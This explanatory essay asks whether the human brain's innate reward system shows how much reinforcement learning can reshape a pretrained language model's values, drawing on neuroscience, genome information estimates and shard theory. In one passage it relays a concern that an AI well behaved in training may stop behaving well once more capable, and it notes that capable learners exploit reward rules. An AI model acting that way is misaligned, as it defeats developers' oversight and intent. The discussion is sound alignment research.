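# The human reward system as an analogy for reinforcement learning on pretrained language models

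## The human case and the claim it is used to test

A language model is a neural network that writes by predicting text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, developers train the network on an enormous body of text, most of it by people, until it predicts the next token well. Researchers call the result a base model. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model produces answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The reward function is the rule that turns situations or outcomes into reward, and the reward signal is the sequence of rewards that the learner receives.

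People learn from reward as well, and so far they are the only learners known for certain to come out of the process with human values. Writers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue) have therefore looked to the human brain for evidence about language models. The claim they bring to it runs roughly like this:

1. Pretraining supplies nearly all of what a language model learns.
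2. Because people wrote the text, what the model learns includes something like human values.
3. The reinforcement learning that follows is small by comparison.
4. So it leaves those values largely intact.

Steps 1 and 3 fairly describe the chatbots of the early 2020s. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), the alignment researcher Quintin Pope thought they described the brain too. In his view, both consist of "an environmental model mostly trained with self-supervised prediction" plus a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning.

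Step 2 is less straightforward than it looks, because a model can represent values without having them, just as a detective can know exactly what a murderer wants without wanting it. A base model has to represent what people value to predict their writing well, but an agent's values, in the sense that matters here, are the things it is itself moved to seek or avoid.

Even if step 2 is true, the argument still depends on the move to step 4, which the human case helps test. If a person's crude reward system has little influence on what that person ends up caring about, then a language model's pretrained values have a decent chance of surviving some reinforcement learning. If its influence is large, the human case counts against the claim.

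### The proposed division of the brain

A world model is what a system has learned about how things are and what happens next. A value function is a learned estimate of how much future reward a situation or a thought leads to. A toddler who brightens at the rattle of a biscuit tin has both. Her world model connects the rattle with biscuits, and her value function rates the rattle highly, although her reward function responds only to the sugar. The value function is easy to confuse with the reward function. An adult's subtle and particular tastes belong to the value function, and the underlying reward function might be quite simple.

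Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed that the brain's learned and innate machinery are in different places. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and a steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem starts life with more or less random connections and learns from experience. The steering subsystem contains circuits specified by the genome, including the innate drives, which are the built-in components of the brain's reward function. These drives make pain bad and eating when hungry good, and Byrnes writes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* that there are "dozens of other things" as well.

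The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone gives a sympathetic account of the scheme in the magazine Asterisk. He compares the cortex at birth to an untrained neural network that could as easily learn to drive a car as to speak, and says the steering subsystem determines what it learns. In support, he cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is about what one would expect if evolution had produced specialized circuits there and left the cortex generic. The finding is suggestive, but a count of cell types can't show what the cells compute.

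The division is contested, and even its supporters qualify it. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and allows that the steering subsystem has some plasticity of its own. Pope, who accepts most of the picture, grants that the genome directly wires up some behaviour, such as the circuits that regulate the heartbeat and probably the reflex that pulls a hand off a stove. Twin studies complicate the division further, because they find that political attitudes are partly heritable, though nobody thinks the genome encodes them directly. Genes might influence these attitudes by adjusting the innate drives, by adjusting how the cortex learns, or through some route that the two-part scheme leaves out. The argument below assumes only that most knowledge comes from experience and that a much smaller innate system supplies reward.

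### Two readings of the same brain

Even the rough version leaves open which part deserves the credit for what people care about.

On what can be called the steering reading, the small innate system sets the course and the vast learner works out how to follow it. Marblestone's comparison of species is the natural evidence. The learning subsystems of humans and squirrels have largely the same structure, he writes, yet humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts, because their steering subsystems direct them to different things. (They also have different bodies, different surroundings and very different amounts of cortex, so the comparison is hardly clean.)

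On the swamping reading, the innate reward system gets a child started, but language, upbringing and culture then accumulate until the original rewards hardly matter. Hunger is as strong as any innate drive, yet a hunger striker defies it for weeks for a political cause that no gene could encode. Knowledge and culture appear to have completely overridden the innate drive.

But the steering reading can also explain the hunger striker. Byrnes believes that people have an innate social drive he calls "Approval Reward", which makes it rewarding, roughly, to think that others think well of you. If he's right, the striker's comrades and the striker's idea of how history will judge the strike both affect an evolved reward function. On this account, the striker got the cause from culture, and an innate drive made it worth starving for. The trouble is that explanations like this are easy to construct,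 because almost any human value can be credited to culture if one looks at its content, or to an innate drive if one looks at its strength.

Shard theory, which Pope developed with the researcher Alex Turner, is an attempt to explain how the two combine. The Center for Human-Compatible AI gives an example in a short summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). A person sees a friend smile, which activates the brain's reward circuitry. The brain then assigns credit by strengthening the thoughts that led up to the reward, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. After enough of these episodes, the person has a lasting tendency that activates in the right context and pushes decisions towards friendship. Pope and Turner call such a tendency a shard. On their theory, a person's values are a collection of these learned shards, each active only in some situations.

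The theory favours steering, since no shard forms without reward. But shards are made of learned material, and the reward circuitry contains no concept of a friend or a joke. Pope also allows for values that are closer to prediction. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he distinguished people's preferences among plans from the plans that occur to them in the first place. Someone asked how to get their mother out of a burning building will think of firefighters carrying her to safety, but not of an explosion that throws her body clear, although that also gets her out. Concern for her safety shapes the list of options before the person compares them. If a good share of human values work this way, a system that has learned to predict people may have picked up some of them without any reward.

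### Size, bandwidth and influence

A reward can be "small" in at least three senses. Specification size is the number of bits it takes to write the reward function. Signal bandwidth is the number of bits the learner receives from the reward signal per unit of time, or per token. Influence is how much the learner's final values would differ if only the reward function changed.

In the board game Go, a simple reward can train a network that evaluates positions in complex ways. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Given the rules of the game, that reward function fits on one line. A win or a loss carries at most one bit of information, which over a game of 200 moves is at most a two-hundredth of a bit per move. The trained network, however, stores its evaluations of positions in millions of numbers.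 Swapping the plus and minus signs would not lengthen the reward function or add information to the signal, but training would then produce a program that plays to lose and evaluates almost every position differently.

So a reward can take very little information to specify, and give the learner very little information, yet still determine everything the learner wants. Conversely, a reward function that takes a billion numbers to write down will have almost no influence if developers use it for only one slight adjustment.

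This matters because the claim's defenders argue that the reward can't have changed the model much, since it is simple or delivers few bits compared with the trillions of tokens in pretraining. That inference is invalid as a general rule, and the Go player is a counterexample.

The conclusion may still be true for language models, and a defender has two reasonable replies. First, AlphaZero began with random weights, so it had no earlier dispositions to compete with the reward in shaping its goals. A language model already has dispositions when reinforcement learning begins, and these may limit the reward's effect. Second, reversing the sign is the most extreme change one can make to a reward function, and developers who aim for helpfulness and slightly miss are making a much smaller error. Small changes to the reward function may produce only small changes in values, in which case outlandish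 values would require an outlandish reward function.

Both replies depend on facts about particular learners, and the second exposes a gap in the definition. V(R, E) denotes the values that a learner ends up with under reward function R in environment E. The influence of reward is then the distance between V(R, E) and V(R′, E), which depends on which alternative reward function R′ one picks. E has to be the environment rather than the learner's experience, because reward can change what a learner experiences. A child with different drives would look at different things, seek out different company and so learn different facts, whereas a base model's training text stays the same whatever anyone later decides to reward. Reward therefore influences a person's values partly through what the person knows.

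The human case can provide direct evidence about influence if there are people whose reward systems differ while their surroundings are alike, or people with similar reward systems and very different surroundings. A count of bits alone can't provide that evidence, however lopsided it is.

### What optimists and critics have made of it

Pope, the best-known optimist here, draws on both readings. On AXRP he described reinforcement learning as a small addition to prediction, "directing that cognitive behemoth in useful directions", which is almost exactly the steering reading. His advice in *My Objections* is similar. He argues that people like ice cream because evolution gave them circuits that reward sugar and fat, so the way to avoid the equivalent in an AI is not to reward it for bad actions. That helps only if reward has a lot of influence. Elsewhere in the same essay he bases his optimism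 on the training data, arguing that its content does more to distinguish one mind from another than the details of the learning process do, and that training on human text will make AIs more like people.

*Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment* quotes Nora Belrose, who has argued alongside Pope that AI will be easy to control, as saying that developers can inspect and alter everything inside a network, which no parent can do with a child. The post, whose author has since withdrawn that version, adds that the innate reward system is remarkably reliable, since nearly everyone ends up with empathy for friends, parental instincts and a desire for revenge. Turner concludes from the human case that crude circuits were enough, so the reward may not have to be specified very precisely.

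Byrnes disputes that the human case is reassuring. He agrees that the innate drives are simple compared with a large trained network, but thinks that a newborn with different drives would grow into an adult with wildly different preferences. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he describes writing a reward function that yields good prosocial motives as an unsolved problem. He also thinks that brains imitate other people differently from the way language models do, which would limit what either side can learn from the comparison.

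Two kinds of optimism conflict. One holds that reward is powerful and that developers control it, the other that reward is weak and that the pretrained model is already decent. Someone could believe a weaker version of both, but the more reliably the innate reward system produces empathy, the more the human case counts against the idea that a small reward leaves a large learner's values alone. The claim under test depends on the second kind of optimism, but much of the optimists' best evidence supports the first.

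### Which part of the human story corresponds to pretraining

The analogy so far has matched pretraining with what a person learns from experience in one lifetime. A rival version treats evolution as pretraining and a lifetime as either a brief adjustment at the end of training or the period when the trained model is in use.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute relies on a version of this claim in a passage that *Arguments for optimism* quotes. Evolution selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success at passing on genes. People came to want food and sex rather than fitness itself, and when they became clever enough to pursue fitness deliberately, they invented condoms instead. Soares expects an AI that behaves well in training to stop doing so in a similar way once its abilities leap ahead.

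Pope answers that evolution works on the wrong level to be compared with pretraining. He matches the genome with a network's training code, since each sets up a learning process, and the brain's connections with the network's weights, since each stores what the process has learned. Pretraining changes the weights directly, but evolution can't pass a grandmother's knowledge into her grandchild's synapses, so each generation has to learn it again. On this view, ancient gazelle hunters and modern ice-cream eaters are the results of separate training runs on different data, so it's no surprise that they turned out differently.

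Pope's mapping is the better one for asking whether a pretrained model outweighs a later reward. A base model's knowledge came from data, and the human counterpart is what people learn from experience. A single life also contains both the learner and the reward function, so it's possible to ask what happens when only one of them varies.

The analogy is imperfect, and the biggest mismatch is timing. A person's reward system runs from birth, alongside prediction, while developers usually apply reinforcement learning to language models only at the end of training. Pope made this point on AXRP, saying that a reward system that switched on only after childhood would be absurd in an animal. He pointed to an experiment in which researchers mixed human preferences into pretraining from the start, which narrows the gap for models trained that way.

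Evolution still has a role in the lifetime mapping. Like the programmer, it is the source of the reward function, and nearly all the information it provides about reward must fit in the genome.

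## How much the genome can specify about reward

DNA has four kinds of base, the chemical letters of the genome, so each position can store two bits. Bases come in pairs, but one base fixes its partner and the pair still holds only two bits. The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium counted 3.055 billion base pairs, leaving out the Y chromosome, in *The complete sequence of a human genome*, and the Y brings the total to about 3.1 billion. The most the genome could hold is therefore:

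3.1 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes

Everyone has two copies of the genome, but they differ at only about one base in a thousand, so the second adds little information. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, gives the larger figure of 3 gigabytes, which assumes each base takes up one byte (eight bits), as it would in a text file.

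A human brain has something like 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. Even at one bit each, they would need about 16,000 times the genome's capacity. But as the neuroscientist Anthony Zador points out in *A critique of pure learning* (2019), recording where a connection goes means picking one neuron out of about 10^11, which takes log₂(10^11) ≈ 37 bits. A full list of connections would therefore take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or roughly 600,000 times the genome's capacity. So people can't inherit their wiring as a list, as a roundworm with 302 neurons can.

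### How much of the genome is available

Most of the 775 megabytes probably does nothing. Biologists disagree about what counts as functional DNA, and *Genomic indicators of gene function* describes two definitions. Projects such as ENCODE count DNA that shows biochemical activity, while their critics count only DNA where a change affects survival or reproduction, since activity can be noise. The critics' definition is more useful here, because selection can't preserve information in DNA that can change without affecting survival or reproduction.

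By that definition, *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) estimates that 253 million bases are functional. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) reports that a later comparison of 240 mammal species gave at least 332 million, or 11.6% of the genome, although only 101 million of them could be identified individually. At two bits per base, the two totals come to 63 and 83 megabytes.

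Comparisons between species can miss DNA that has become important only recently. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, used variation among living people instead. They inferred that mutations are harmful in about 7–9% of the noncoding genome (the part that doesn't specify proteins), close to the older figures. Comparisons between species may also count DNA that isn't important. Barroso and Ragsdale (2026), in *Strong correlations between mutation rates and selective constraint in the human genome?*, estimated lower mutation rates in conserved noncoding DNA, and one explanation they leave open is that some sites look conserved only because they seldom mutate.

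Even 63 megabytes is probably too much, because a base under selection can hold less than two bits. Selection stores two bits if it fixes the base exactly, but weak selection only makes one base more likely than another. Most of the harmful mutations that Di and colleagues inferred are only weakly harmful. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, simulated 1,000 sites with two variants each. Specifying every site exactly would have taken 1,000 bits, but weak selection maintained only 88.

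So 60 to 85 megabytes is a generous estimate for everything the genome specifies, including the kidneys and immune system. Nobody yet knows what share of that goes to reward. When Patel asked Marblestone for an estimate, he had none, but said that much of the genome goes toward making a working cell, which humans have in common with yeast.

The share of DNA that is for reward may also not be well defined, because the same gene can help specify many kinds of neuron. *Mapping the transcriptional diversity of genetically and anatomically defined cell populations* (Sugino, Clark and colleagues, 2019) compared nearly 200 populations of cells in the mouse brain. The neurons differed in their combinations of certain transcription factors, which are proteins that switch other genes on and off. Ten such factors, each either on or off, can distinguish up to 1,024 kinds of cell, and the same factor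 can help define both a neuron involved in hunger and one that has nothing to do with it.

### Wiring rules and the genomic bottleneck

If the genome can't list the brain's connections, it has to specify rules that produce them. Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. His simplest example is the rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, which is enough to wire a grid of any size. Another is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game.

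The grid rule determines the connections by itself, while the Go rule only states a goal, and another process has to search for a network that meets it. A reward function is a short specification like the Go rule. The genome can use both kinds of rule, and Zador thinks animals depend heavily on wiring they are born with. For instance, closely related species of deer mice dig differently shaped burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

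This is evidence against the view that the genome supplies little beyond a reward function and a blank learner, but it isn't decisive. The fostering experiment rules out learning from parents, but a mouse could inherit a digging routine or a liking for long tunnels, and either would produce the same result.

Zador also worked on *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which tested how much ability can pass through such a bottleneck. The experiment used a small network, the "genome", to generate the connections of a much larger one. Every neuron in the large network has a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecular tags that help real neurons find their partners. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the large network.

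The researchers trained the two networks in alternation. They trained the large one on a task for a while, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connection strengths. They replaced the large network's connections with this approximation and started again. In outline, the aim was to find a genome G that minimizes

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

where E₀ is the large network's error before it has done any learning of its own, H is the size of the genome, and γ sets how heavily size counts. In practice they chose a size and then minimized the error.

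On image recognition, where a random network gets 10% right, the generated networks did well before any further training:

| Task | Connections and other parameters in the large network | Compression | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
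| Colour photographs in ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the digit network's connections, accuracy fell back to 10%, so the genome had captured their arrangement and not just their typical strengths. Compression went further on the video game BeamRider, which the large network had learned by reinforcement learning. From its first episode, a network generated at about 3,500-fold compression played almost as well as a trained one. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports similar compression in recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself.

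The bottleneck improved these networks' initial performance but not their ability to learn. Shuvaev and colleagues found that a generated network improved on the photographs at the same rate as a random network that had reached the same level of performance.

A 3,500-fold compression is well short of the 16,000-fold minimum for human synapses, and these tasks are tiny compared with what the brain does. The method also copies learned connections back into the genome, which biological inheritance can't do, although the researchers argue that natural selection can have a similar net effect. Still, the results make it plausible that a small genome could specify useful abilities as well as rewards, in which case those 60 to 85 megabytes have to encode both innate knowledge and reward.

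The researchers also rewarded a simulated cheetah for moving forward quickly. Networks that started from random connections often learned to tumble on their heads or slide along on their backs, while networks generated from a compressed genome learned only conventional running. When several strategies earn about the same reward, the starting connections may therefore determine which one the learner adopts, and a language model's pretraining might do the same. However, the genome-generated connections themselves came from rounds of training on that reward, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the prior from the effect of the reward. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) suggests more generally that genome-like compression filters out bizarre errors, but one simulated cheetah is weak evidence for that.

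### What the brain's cell types suggest

Nobody can determine the reward function directly from DNA, so some researchers study the brain that develops from it. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, compare the number of neurons in each region of the mouse brain with the number of cell types, which biologists distinguish by their active genes. They sort the regions into Byrnes's learning subsystem, which includes the hippocampus, and his steering subsystem, which includes the pallidum.

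They propose that the number of types T in a region grows with the number of neurons N as a power law, T = cN^a, with a different exponent a for each subsystem. The exponent is below 1 in the learning subsystem, so types increase much more slowly than neurons, and above 1 in the steering subsystem, so types increase faster than neurons. To illustrate with made-up exponents, a region with ten times as many neurons would have 1.6 times as many types if a were 0.2, and 16 times as many if a were 1.2.

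Their explanation is that a general learning system can grow by copying. The same kinds of cell can process faces or music, depending on their input, so a bigger cortex needs more cells but little new design. This could explain how the cortex doubled in size relative to that of chimpanzees in about six million years. Adding innate circuits takes more new design. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in sequence, with adjustments for breathing and for what is in the mouth and stomach. The circuitry for swallowing doesn't help with thirst or itching, which need circuits of their own.

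Marblestone told Patel that a separate circuit needs separate types of cell because neurons have to find the right partners without any learning. If two types of neuron have matching proteins on their surfaces, they can form a synapse when they meet. Identical cells can't be told apart this way, so a special connection needs either its own cell types or some other special wiring rule.

The basic observation looks solid. In the 2023 mouse study that Marblestone cites, *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, the midbrain had the most cell types, followed by the hypothalamus. But the number of types depends on how finely researchers divide the cells. Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas*, sorted mouse brain cells into more than 5,000 clusters, or about 300 broader subclasses. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human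 hypothalamus* divides the same set of cells into anywhere from 4 to 452 clusters. This result confirms that the human hypothalamus is varied too, but it doesn't test the comparison with the cortex.

Yao and colleagues (2023) report in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* that the mouse hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain have many clusters, but these differ less from one another than the clusters in regions with fewer of them. A single area of cortex often contains more clusters than a single nucleus (a small, distinct group of neurons) in the hypothalamus or brainstem. These deep regions are diverse largely because they have many nuclei with different contents. This fits the idea of many small special-purpose circuits but makes the contrast with the cortex less stark.

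The pattern may have other explanations. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* finds that a marmoset neuron's gene activity still partly reflects the part of the embryonic brain it came from, so some of the diversity might be a trace of development, with no special role in behaviour. A correlation across the regions of a mouse brain can't show which explanation is right. Chen and Macosko also don't offer entirely independent support for the two-part scheme, since they credit Byrnes with inspiring it.

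Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itching, nausea or something like the experience of social isolation. This is causal evidence that at least some steering cells are involved in specific drives. But reflexes and bodily functions such as swallowing and breathing aren't rewards. If a large share of the cell types run these, the total number of cell types is a much poorer measure of the reward function's size than their description of the whole steering subsystem as a reward function suggests.

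### A thousand short rules

In the interview, Patel compared the brain's reward function to computer code. He said a reward can be a single line of Python, so evolution might need only a thousand such lines, which wouldn't take up much space. Marblestone agreed and talked about code for spiders, friends, mating and eye contact.

At 100 characters per line, 1,000 lines take up 100 kilobytes. That is about one part in 7,750 of the whole genome, or one part in 630 of the smaller estimate for its functional portion. These figures illustrate the scale and are not measurements.

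Cell types provide the basis for another rough guess. Suppose the steering subsystem has 1,000 types of neuron and the genome specifies, for every ordered pair, whether the first type connects to the second. A table of these connections would have a million yes-or-no entries and take up 125 kilobytes. With 5,000 types, it would take up about 3 megabytes. Including connection strengths would increase the total, though regular patterns in the table would reduce it. The true figure could plausibly be ten times larger or smaller than these guesses.

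The code version also leaves out the detectors its rules depend on, which the genome has to specify too. A rule like "if a spider is near, subtract reward" needs something that detects spiders. Marblestone explains in Asterisk that the steering subsystem has its own sensory systems, including the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system that responds to motion, faces and threats.

Even so, the innate part of reward could be a hundred times larger than the thousand-line estimate and still fit easily in functional DNA. AI alignment optimists who call the innate part small are very probably right.

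### Why a short specification can produce a complicated reward

A description of a hundred kilobytes can still be complex. That is about 17,000 words of English, enough for a fairly detailed legal code. The length of a description also depends on what reads it. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that makes a given machine U produce x. Switching to a different machine changes that length by at most a constant, roughly the size of a program that translates between the two. The constant hardly matters for very long descriptions, but it could easily exceed 100 kilobytes.

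For the genome, the machine is a fertilized egg and the body it develops in. The egg already contains machinery for reading DNA, and chemistry produces much that no gene has to describe. A computer couldn't use the same 100 kilobytes without simulating all this, so a developer can't conclude that 100 kilobytes of code would be enough to reproduce human reward.

The brain's reward function can also make use of things the genome never described. In symbols, the reward in a situation x might be

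R(x) = g(s(x), φ(x))

where s stands for the innate senses, φ for detectors that the brain has learned, and g for the innate rule that combines them. The genome specifies g and s, along with a procedure for learning φ. On Byrnes's theory, as Marblestone reports it in Asterisk, there may be hundreds to thousands of these learned detectors, which predict innate reactions from learned concepts. An adult can then feel ashamed in front of an eminent scientist, although no gene contains the concept of a scientist.

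If this is right, the genome gives the size of only the innate part of the reward function. The adult function may be far larger, because φ depends on a world model, and it will differ between two people with identical genes and different lives. This makes the effects of reward and experience harder to separate, since changing the environment changes φ and therefore the reward, even when the innate rules stay the same. Anyone who argues that the reward is simple therefore needs to specify whether they mean the innate part or the adult function.

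The same ambiguity affects language models. Developers now often reward a model for solving a maths problem or for writing code that passes a set of tests, as Patel describes. A program that compares a model's final answer with the correct one may need only a single line of about 100 bytes, but it also needs the correct answers. A key to 100,000 problems, at 20 characters each, is 2 megabytes, which is twenty times the thousand-line estimate for the brain. A program that tests code needs the tests and the software that runs them. Whether a language model's reward takes fewer bytes to specify than a person's therefore depends on whether one counts the model's answer key and the person's innate senses.

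The two reward functions clearly differ in what they cover. A maths checker with a million answers still rewards only correct ones, while even a fairly short innate reward function may include pain, loneliness, embarrassment and play. Chen and Macosko suspect that alignment is difficult partly because developers train powerful learners without a comparably varied set of drives. Cell counts can't test this hypothesis. A longer list of rewards would also give a capable learner more rules to exploit, as modern people already exploit their taste for sugar.

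## How innate reward attaches to concepts the brain has learned

A rule like "subtract reward when a friend is disappointed in you" refers to a concept that no newborn has. People learn the concept of a friend from experience, and certain neurons in the cortex come to represent it. The genome can't contain an instruction to connect those particular neurons to reward, because which neurons they will be depends on experiences the person hasn't had yet. The same problem arises for the concepts of debt and death.

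Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he compares what people know to an enormous list of unlabelled entries, each recording that one numbered pattern predicts another. Regions of the cortex specialize, so the genome can roughly determine where patterns in sound and vision will end up. But this is far too coarse to pick out the particular concepts that reward should attach to. Hearing that an acquaintance finds you attractive may be thrilling or alarming depending on who it is, even though the news consists of the same kinds of data either way.

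### Turner's argument

Turner drew a strong conclusion from this problem in 2022. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The concepts that people care about belong to a learned world model, which is probably in the cortex.
2. The cortex probably starts out with random connections, so nothing fixes in advance which neurons will encode a given concept.
3. The genome can wire a circuit only to neurons whose location is predictable.
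4. So it can't build a circuit that is active when, and only when, a person is thinking about death, or family, or being cheated.
5. So most human values and biases must come from simpler innate machinery acting on a brain that learns.

Turner means only that the genome can't do this directly. The genome does help to produce the adult brain, including its concept of death. It could also work through the senses. The cells that carry signals out of the retina are in a predictable place, so the genome could wire a detector for cute faces to them and have the detector trigger reward.

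Developers face a similar obstacle. If they want an AI to value trees, they can expect the trained network to have a concept of trees, but before training, they can't write code that will find that concept.

Step 2 isn't certain, because concepts may form in predictable positions relative to one another, with edges leading to shapes and shapes to people. Turner answers that people blind from birth have a very different arrangement of functional brain areas, yet care about others as much as anyone does. A critic replies that a different physical layout might not affect the relationships between concepts that an innate reward circuit would rely on. That's possible, but the evidence from blind people makes it hard to believe that a circuit tied to one location is the main reason people care about each other.

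The objections to step 3 were better. A circuit could find a concept without having its address if the genome stored a few examples. For the concept of a tree, the genome could store some highly compressed pictures of trees, and once the brain had matured, the circuit could select the neurons that responded to them most strongly. The concept of death might be identified as something that comes after serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves an animal unable to act. The examples or description would only need to distinguish the concept from the others the brain has learned, not define it exactly.

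Turner's side answered that illness and sleep are also concepts that the genome would have to locate. Children often need to be told that death isn't a long sleep, which would be odd if evolution had prepared the brain to form the concept of death. Fear of death hardly needs its own circuit, since dying would prevent a person from getting almost anything else they want.

Animals also had systems for regulating hunger and temperature and responding to danger long before they had anything like a human cortex. These older systems send the cortex signals about the state of the body, and the cortex learns to predict them. This links concepts that matter for survival to bodily states, which is why just imagining a stranger with a knife can make the heart race. Turner accepts that some of this happens but has asked for evidence that it extends to abstract concepts. The knife example doesn't provide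 it, because strangers and knives are things one can see.

Turner put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting concepts at 4%, then 8%, then 3%. These figures depend heavily on what counts as access, and one critic suggested comparing how much information a person's genome G and environment E each give about a value V that the person ends up with. These amounts are the mutual information I(G; V) and I(E; V), measured in bits. Comparing them avoids any argument about the word "directly", but both depend on how much people differ. If everyone has the same innate drive, the genome gives no information about who has the value, even if nobody would have it without the drive.

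The replies weaken step 4 as a claim about what is possible, but they don't support the idea of a hardwired connection from a learned concept to reward. They mostly describe what the "simpler innate machinery" in step 5 could be. Although the genome can't specify where the brain will store a concept, it can encode a crude test that the right concept will tend to pass.

### From a skittering shape to the word "spider"

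Byrnes proposes that the brain learns a connection from the neurons that represent spiders to a location the genome has already fixed, so the genome doesn't have to specify which neurons those are.

The first component is a crude detector in the steering subsystem. In *Two subsystems*, from his series introducing the theory, Byrnes gives the example of a mouse. A dark blob expanding in the upper part of its view often means that a bird is diving at it, so the mouse genome connects a blob detector to a circuit for running away. The visual cortex can't serve as the detector, because it learns its patterns from scratch and may not learn the blob pattern. Byrnes concludes that the brain's two visual systems aren't redundant, though some writers have thought they were.

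In his interview with Patel, Marblestone suggested that people have a similar detector, which makes them flinch when something small, dark and high in contrast moves quickly towards the body. The detector contains no concept of a spider, so it will react to a centipede but not to a venomous spider that is sitting still.

The second component is a predictor, which Byrnes also calls a thought assessor. Its inputs are whatever concepts are active in the world model, and it learns to output a forecast of the flinch a fraction of a second ahead. In its simplest form, such a predictor would compute

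p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each x is 1 if the person is thinking of a particular concept and 0 if not, and each w is a learned weight. When the flinch comes or fails to come, every weight changes by

Δwᵢ = η(r − p)xᵢ

where r is 1 for a flinch and 0 for none, and η sets the speed of learning. The rule has the same form as learning from a reward prediction error (the gap between received and expected reward), but here the prediction is of a flinch.

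Suppose η is 0.5 and a girl meets her first spider in the cellar. She is aware of both the spider and the cellar when she flinches, and the predictor has forecast nothing, so both weights rise from 0 to 0.5. Later she spends an hour in the cellar. She is nervous at first, but nothing happens and the steering subsystem eventually calms her down. That counts as r = 0, so the weight for the cellar falls to 0.25. Then a spider runs at her in the garden, and the weight for spiders rises to 0.75.

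Now someone tells her there's a spider on her back. The detector doesn't react, because it receives no image of her back and can't process English. But the words activate her concept of a spider, the predictor outputs 0.75, and she shudders. A book about spiders could have the same effect. The predictor generalizes this widely because the world model has already connected the animal, the picture and the word.

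Byrnes argues that her fear can outlast a few false alarms because the predictor's output produces the reaction unless the steering subsystem receives evidence to the contrary. Without such evidence, the reaction matches the prediction, so there is no error to learn from. The weights change only when the steering subsystem overrides the predictor, as when she eventually calms down in the cellar.

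The predictor must also link the reaction to the right thought. If the girl had been daydreaming about a singer when the spider appeared, she might have learned to shudder at the singer. Byrnes thinks an innate reflex prevents this by drawing both her eyes and her attention to the spider, and that the predictor learns only while she is attending to what she sees.

This avoids Turner's obstacle because the predictor's output goes to a fixed place. The neurons that represent spiders could be anywhere, but the genome determines where the circuit for flinching is, so a signal that arrives there has a definite meaning.

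Byrnes calls his confidence in the detectors and predictors "rock-solid". They are the best-supported part of the theory because they amount to a version of ordinary conditioning, in which an animal learns to react to whatever comes before something painful or pleasant. The spider example is less certain, because according to another theory people have no innate fear of spiders, only a tendency to notice spider-like shapes, which makes the fear easier to learn. If so, the innate part would be even simpler.

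### Embarrassment before a respected stranger

Social drives are harder to explain, because no shape or sound reliably means that an important person thinks less of you. Marblestone gave the example of worrying that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, might hear the podcast and decide that Marblestone had described his ideas badly.

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes uses the spider mechanism by itself to explain a simpler case, a small child's fear of strangers. Innate detectors respond to the sight, sound and smell of an adult, and by default this frightens the child. The predictors then learn to predict fear in response to that particular adult. If the adult stays and plays and nothing bad happens, the steering subsystem calms the child, and the predictors learn to predict calm instead. The child ends up afraid of strangers but not of familiar adults, even though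 the innate rule applies to all adults. Byrnes offers this as a practice example and isn't sure that it happens in children.

Embarrassment also requires some way for the steering subsystem to register what another person feels. Byrnes's proposal has four steps:

1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking all activate one signal in the steering subsystem, which means roughly "thinking of another person". A learned predictor can activate it too, so the person needn't be present.
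2. Meanwhile, another predictor learns from the person's own feelings. It comes to forecast displeasure whenever the concept of being displeased is active.
3. When the first signal comes on, attention to one's own body drops for a fraction of a second. Any feeling that is active in the world model at that moment is likely to be one associated with the other person.
4. The second predictor responds to that feeling as it would to one's own, but it doesn't learn from it. The steering subsystem now has a forecast of displeasure together with a sign that someone else is in mind, which is enough to indicate that the other person is displeased.

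In outline, the resulting reward is

reward = f × a × u

where u is the other person's apparent pleasure (positive) or displeasure (negative), a is how much seems to be at stake, and f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. For Marblestone's imagined listener, u is negative, a is large and f is presumably positive, so the thought is unpleasant. An enemy's annoyance would be enjoyable.

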